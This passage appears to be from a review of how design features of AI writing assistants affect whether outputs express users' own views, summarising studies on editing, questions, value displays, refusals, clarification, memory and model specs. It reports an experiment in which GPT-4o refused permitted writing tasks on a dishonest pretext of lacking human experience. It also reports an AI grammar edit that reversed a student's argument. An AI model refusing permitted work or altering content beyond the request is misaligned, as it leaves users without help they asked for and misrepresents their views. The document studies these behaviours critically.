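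People may also claim more credit for work done with AI than others would give them. The marketing researcher Dr Tuk, in Workplace Insight's *People think GenAI is perfectly fine in their own work*, says that people overestimate their share of such work because they believe they used AI only for inspiration. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites a study by Draxler and colleagues in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. So a user's statement that a text is hers is weak evidence that it expresses her view.

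### Where the argument holds

The expression premise still holds for apologies, condolences, love letters and statements of conviction. For routine emails and factual texts, it is enough that the sender accepts what the text commits her to. The departure premise holds as a claim about general tendencies, though AI may represent some individuals better than their own writing would. The approval premise holds when the user missed something that matters, or when the output changed her mind without giving her reasons. If she knew her view beforehand, read the draft carefully and would defend it, her approval is good evidence that the draft is hers.

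The conclusion about autonomy needs a further premise, because a message can misrepresent someone without reducing his control over his life, and choosing to delegate can be an exercise of autonomy. The missing premise is that the output commits him to something he wouldn't have chosen, or changes what he later thinks or does in a way he would reject.

The resident's unedited comment to the council comes closest to satisfying all these conditions. It states a conviction, she didn't check it, and the council counts it in favour of a plan she opposes. If many of her neighbours use the same assistant, their comments may lean the same way. An email confirming the time of a meeting satisfies almost none of the conditions, so the sender's approval is enough.

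The man's apology falls in between. Sending it may not have made him any less autonomous, but he told his sister something false about his week and let an assistant do the thinking she would have expected him to do. If she found out, she could fairly complain, however happy he was with the message.

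## Design features that widen or narrow the gap

The assistant that wrote the man's apology to his sister could instead have left him a draft to rewrite, asked how he felt before writing anything, remembered how he usually writes to her, or declined to write the apology for him. Researchers have tested versions of most of these features, but with different tasks and measures, so the features are easier to judge individually than to rank.

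### Editing a draft towards one's own style

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* tested the editing of AI drafts with 81 people, on kinds of writing where they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants listed some details for each piece. For some pieces, an OpenAI model turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, which the participant edited for at least two minutes. Participants wrote the other pieces without AI.

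Editing made the drafts more like each participant's own writing, by 0.55 standard deviations on the software's measure of style, and less like typical AI text, by 0.41. The drafts moved further towards the participant's own style than towards other people's, so editing did more than make them sound generally human. But the edited drafts were still much closer to AI text than to their writers' unassisted work, by 1.43 standard deviations. They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to their own writers' unassisted work. Participants seem to have made different additions but kept much the same parts of the drafts.

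Many of the edits that brought texts closer to their writers' usual style were small. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Apparent typos had the same effect, so the software's measure of style includes some habits that a writer might want to lose.

That may be one reason why writers' sense of success, which was as high for edited texts as for their own writing, only loosely matched the measured style (a correlation of 0.24). The software may also have underestimated their success because it compared different kinds of writing. Even a well-edited eulogy might differ in style from the same person's unassisted apology.

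Participants found editing slightly less demanding than writing alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would choose it for such writing in future. Those who preferred to write alone cared more about the drafts' lack of originality. Some people had more problems to fix than others, such as American spellings or missing religious language. Editing therefore narrows the gap for someone who would otherwise send the draft unedited, but may widen it for someone who would otherwise write alone.

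### Guiding questions

An assistant can also ask questions and leave the writing to the user. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) compared such questions with suggested text in gratitude writing, an exercise meant to improve wellbeing. In the study, 401 people spent at least 15 minutes writing either a thank-you letter or a private reflection. For about half of them, GPT-4o suggested how to continue whenever they paused for a second. The others got a question after 20 seconds without typing, or whenever they asked for one. One question was about how a friendship had affected the writer's experience of a hobby.

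People who got questions gave themselves slightly more ownership of the text on a slider that divided it between themselves and the AI. This difference didn't appear on a separate scale for how far the text felt like their own. The two groups also gave similar ratings for how well the text matched what they had meant to express, which is the closest of these measures to an authenticity gap.

One reason may be that people accepted few of the suggestions, 12% in letters and 18% in reflections. Those who accepted more tended to claim less ownership (a correlation of −0.43). But this doesn't show that accepting suggestions caused the lower ownership, since people with less to say may have accepted more of them.

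People rated suggestions easier to use than questions, and their balance of positive over negative feelings improved with suggestions but not with questions. Among those who got questions, 15% said they hardly used the help or didn't need it, though 12% said it made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those who got suggestions. One person complained that pausing to read a question triggered another one, and "it would snowball".

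Nobody in the experiment wrote without AI, so it can't show whether either kind of help was better than none. The questions also came later than the suggestions, so timing may explain some of the differences.

### Showing users the AI's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an AI's suggestions after seeing its values. The researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, at least ten times each, and displayed its typical answers as bar charts. One chart showed how it rated the importance of family, work, religion and other parts of life.

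They then had 149 people in India and the United States write two short pieces with suggestions from GPT-4o. One group saw no values, and another saw the AI's values before writing. A third group answered the same survey questions before seeing the AI's values, and a fourth did the same but saw the AI's answers beside their own.

The AI supplied 36% of the text for people who saw no values and 24% for people who were simply shown the AI's values. The latter group's essays were also less alike, and more of them included personal details (60% against 39%). Gao and colleagues had expected the side-by-side comparison to work best, but neither that nor showing the AI's values after people had answered the survey themselves significantly affected reliance. The researchers suggest that comparing themselves with the AI made people see it as more human and trust it more, or that bar charts seemed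 too crude a picture of their values, but they didn't test either explanation.

The evidence for the simple display is also weaker than it looks. The main analysis treats each person's two essays as independent, although someone who relies on AI for one essay will probably rely on it for the other. Most suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts, so few people can have reduced their reliance on the AI because they noticed it expressing those values. The display may instead have reminded people in general that the AI had a point of view.

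This result is surprising because warnings about slanted or distorted writing did not work in other experiments. Users may find it easier to write more of a text themselves than to spot what is wrong with a finished paragraph. The display takes the user only a minute or so, but it may mislead her, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a model's stated opinions poorly predict how it edits.

### Declining part of a task

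A refusal interrupts the user more than a question or a chart does, and is meant to make a writer consider whether she wanted an AI to do that part at all. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) studied how 22 creative writers reacted to refusals. The writers brought works in progress and three typical requests, for planning, drafting and revising. GPT-4o first answered the requests normally and then refused them in several tones, from romantic to scolding. In each refusal, GPT-4o explained what it lacked and why it was wrong to ask, then suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café for inspiration.

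The researchers counted a refusal as accepted if the writer was willing to think about when to use AI, rather than ignoring the message or switching to another system. Writers were more willing to accept refusals of work they considered creative, such as inventing a plot, than of technical tasks such as correcting grammar. After the AI refused to give feedback on a story about a real religion, one writer thought it might have misled them into writing something their audience wouldn't like.

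They disagreed about timing and tone. One said they might give up if the AI refused at the beginning, when their ideas were vague, while another said a refusal would spoil their enjoyment once they knew what they wanted. Some preferred encouragement, but a few found criticism motivating.

These were reactions in a paid interview, and nobody wrote anything new afterwards, so the study can't show whether refusals lead to work that better expresses its writer. People with a deadline would probably be less patient. The refusals also raise a problem of honesty, because the model refused on the grounds that it lacked the human experience the task required, just after producing what the writer had asked for.

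A refusal seems more defensible if the user has asked for it in advance. A novelist might tell her assistant to discuss her dialogue but never to write any, even if she begs. Like the man who wants help to stop scrolling, she would be using the assistant to help her act on a desire she endorses rather than one she doesn't.

### Asking before answering

The nurse's assistant could have asked how sure she was before it wrote to her manager. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, made an early test of language models as interviewers. They described the aim as minimising

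$$\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat f)$$

where $C(s)$ is what it costs the user to provide the information $s$, and $A(f, \hat f)$ is how far the model's predictions $\hat f$ are from the user's own judgements $f$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much extra effort a better prediction is worth.

In one set of experiments, 388 people described their preferences on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. Some wrote a paragraph. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions, or invented examples for them to judge. GPT-4 then used what they had said to predict their answers to new cases.

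In one conversation, a participant answered the model's questions about whether stealing bread was ethical. The participant said it was ethical to steal a loaf for a starving child, because the child was in need. The model's next question was about someone who could afford the bread but found the store closed. The participant said no, because the theft would damage the store. Someone writing a paragraph about stealing bread would probably mention hunger, but might not think of a case where the store is closed.

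The questions and examples led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, although the difference on bread could have been due to chance. Participants generally found answering no more demanding than writing a paragraph. They could also describe their own views inaccurately in the paragraphs. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

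Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the questions had changed people's preferences. They compared how people judged the new cases after talking to GPT-4 and after writing a paragraph, and found no difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because each method had 20–30 people per topic, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

More recent systems try to choose their questions carefully. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) keeps a list of preference profiles the user might have, with a probability for each, and uses it to choose a question. The value of asking is the expected improvement in the result:

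$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_a\!\left[\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d) \mid a]\right] - \max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d)]$$

Here $d$ is a draft, $a$ is the user's answer and $U$ is how good the draft is for her. Suppose the assistant estimates a 70% chance that the nurse wants a confident email and a 30% chance that she wants a hedged one. A suitable draft is worth 10 points to her and an unsuitable one nothing. Without asking, the assistant can expect at most 7 points. If it asks and she answers accurately, it can expect 10, a gain of 3. It should ask if the interruption is a loss to her of less than 3 points.

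If the assistant were 95% sure that she wanted a confident email, the question would be worth only half a point, and it would probably not ask. Not asking saves most people time. But if the assistant is confident because most nurses want confident emails, the nurses who don't will get the wrong draft before they can say so.

People also tire of questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant with simulated users who lose patience, then tried it with people who could stop answering at any time. A system can also avoid recording preferences that people don't have. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* includes instructions for a model to ask, for example, how much detail the user wants on a scale from 1 to 5. If she has no strong preference, the model should leave that subject out of her profile. This wouldn't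 help if she had no preference but picked 3 to be polite.

Asking users about their preferences can also make them less careful with the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement, such as installation within a week, with an open preference, such as whether to do the work oneself. The assistant asked half of the participants about two of the preferences before answering. Everyone saw one response that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

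Participants who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the response (55 seconds against 81). They accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, while participants who got no questions accepted 39%. They were also more likely to accept a faulty response if the error was in a part that a question had covered (60% against 43%). For example, a participant might say he wanted to install the lock himself, then get one that he could install but that took two weeks to arrive.

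Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant asked no question about a preference, it picked an option at random, which gave people more reason to want changes unrelated to the error. This might also explain part of the difference between 60% and 43%. But when an error was in a part that a question had covered, people pointed it out only 23% of the time, compared with 37% elsewhere. Getting what they had just asked for probably made some people stop checking. Asking questions can therefore narrow the gap on one point while making the user less likely to notice a gap on another.

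### Memory and personalised reward models

An assistant with memory doesn't have to ask the same questions again. It stores information about the user, such as that she hates exclamation marks, and adds what seems relevant to later requests. A personalised reward model changes how the system scores possible outputs for her. One simple version adds her own tastes to the reward $r(y)$ learned from everyone:

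$$r_i(y) = r(y) + \sum_k w_{ik}\,\phi_k(y)$$

Each $\phi_k(y)$ measures a feature of output $y$, such as how hedged it is, and $w_{ik}$ is how much user $i$ likes that feature. In the example where 70 of 100 raters preferred a confident email, the confident draft's reward was higher by 0.85. If the nurse's liking for hedged emails adds 2 points to the hedged draft, that draft leads by 1.15, and the model predicts she would choose it about 76% of the time.

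*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated how much users' tastes vary. When responses were equally accurate, people differed most over links, emoji and tables, followed by hedging, length and bold text. A shared reward model can't satisfy all users, and most of these differences seem harmless to accommodate.

The same research estimated that 16% of users gave no weight to accuracy when choosing between responses. A reward model that copied their choices faithfully would stop rewarding accuracy for them. But these users may have been unable to tell which response was more accurate. If so, personalisation would move the assistant closer to their revealed preferences and further from what they would want with full information. A developer could avoid this by personalising style while keeping the same standard of accuracy for everyone.

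Memory can also tie a user to an old profile. Suppose a woman has sent 200 emails with formal greetings and now prefers informal ones. If her assistant gives every email equal weight, she must send another 200 before the record is evenly split. If each email counts for 5% less than the one after it, 14 will be enough. But with this faster method, the assistant also discounts preferences she still holds. If she asked for no religious language in a condolence letter, that request would have less than 1% of its original weight after another 100 emails, when she might need it again. This is a small version of Lang's Anchoring Problem, and no single rate of forgetting will suit both preferences.

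If she leaves the assistant's formal greetings in because changing them is a nuisance, the assistant can also mistake its own habits for hers, as the film agent did with comedies. It would be safer to give more weight to what she writes or changes herself, and to let her see and correct the profile, as Fell's participants did. For more important changes, the assistant could ask her, much as Lang's adviser does, though that again takes her time.

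Tests of personalisation can easily miss a system's failure to keep up with changes in what a user wants. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training a model on users' replies to its responses. In one evaluation, other models played users with written profiles, such as someone who wants detailed and professional answers, and judged which responses suited those profiles better. The profiles never changed, so the evaluation could show whether a system learns a stable taste but not whether it detects a change in a real person's taste.

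### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should treat users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, lists what the company wants Claude to consider: users' immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. These overlap with the standards of comparison and can conflict in the same way.

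Askell and Carlsmith hold that users have the right to decide matters within their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how someone wants a software bug fixed, it can object but should try to fix it their way. It should also consider users' long-term interests, which means avoiding flattery and not encouraging reliance that isn't good for them. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. By that reasoning, Claude could reasonably hold the novelist to her rule about dialogue.

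They also say that someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want radical changes, so Claude should not make substantive edits to the content. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, but no more than necessary on simple tasks it carries out for the user.

The document relies mostly on Claude's judgement rather than strict rules, which helps in unforeseen cases but makes compliance harder to check. Askell and Carlsmith accept that Claude won't always behave as intended. In the grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's comparison of benefits and drawbacks. This is a clear example of what they say Claude should avoid, although that model may have been trained before they finished the document.

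OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models behave. The spec ranks instructions from a product's developer above those from its users. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, give an example in which a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku. A user writing a romantic haiku for a partner asks for three to choose from, but the model should still give only one. Perfect compliance with the spec can therefore leave a gap between the output and what the user asked for. Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude to respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that use it.

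Guo and Wolfe tested compliance with 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These results call for some caution because GPT-5 Thinking scored highest while grading its own responses, although people had checked the grading instructions against their own judgements.

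The test gives only a rough picture because it has fewer than three prompts for each part, and most are simple everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe report an overall score and compare broad sections of the Spec, so their results don't show how well models preserve a writer's voice or respect users' autonomy. A more direct test would ask models to improve the flow of essays and have the writers check whether their arguments had changed.

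### The features compared

In this table, the strength of the evidence refers to the feature's effect on the gap, and not to whether users liked it.

| Feature | Effect on the gap | Strength of the evidence | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an AI draft | Narrows the gap in style compared with the raw draft, but leaves traces of AI style | Fairly good for measured style; unclear how much the remaining traces matter to writers | Time spent editing; some people have more to fix |
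| Guiding questions | May increase the sense of ownership; no clear effect on how well the text matches what the writer meant | Weak and mixed | Harder to use than suggested text; less improvement in mood |
| Showing the AI's values | A simple display may lead people to write more themselves; no clear benefit from a side-by-side comparison | Weak: one small experiment that measured reliance | Little time, but the display may not reflect how the AI writes |
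| Declining part of a task | Unknown; may prompt writers to reconsider what they use AI for | Very weak: interviews with 22 writers | Interruption, annoyance and possibly lost help |
| Asking before answering | Narrows the gap on the points the questions cover | Moderate for better predictions; fairly good for reduced checking | Time spent answering; errors are easier to miss |
| Memory and personalised reward models | Should narrow gaps in stable tastes, but can widen them when tastes change or choices reflect mistakes | Good reason to expect some benefit, but little direct evidence over time | Checking and correcting the profile; loss of privacy |
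| Developers' written rules | Unknown; depends on whether models follow them and whose instructions take priority | Weak: compliance tests cover the rules only broadly | Little effort, but a developer's instructions may override the user's |
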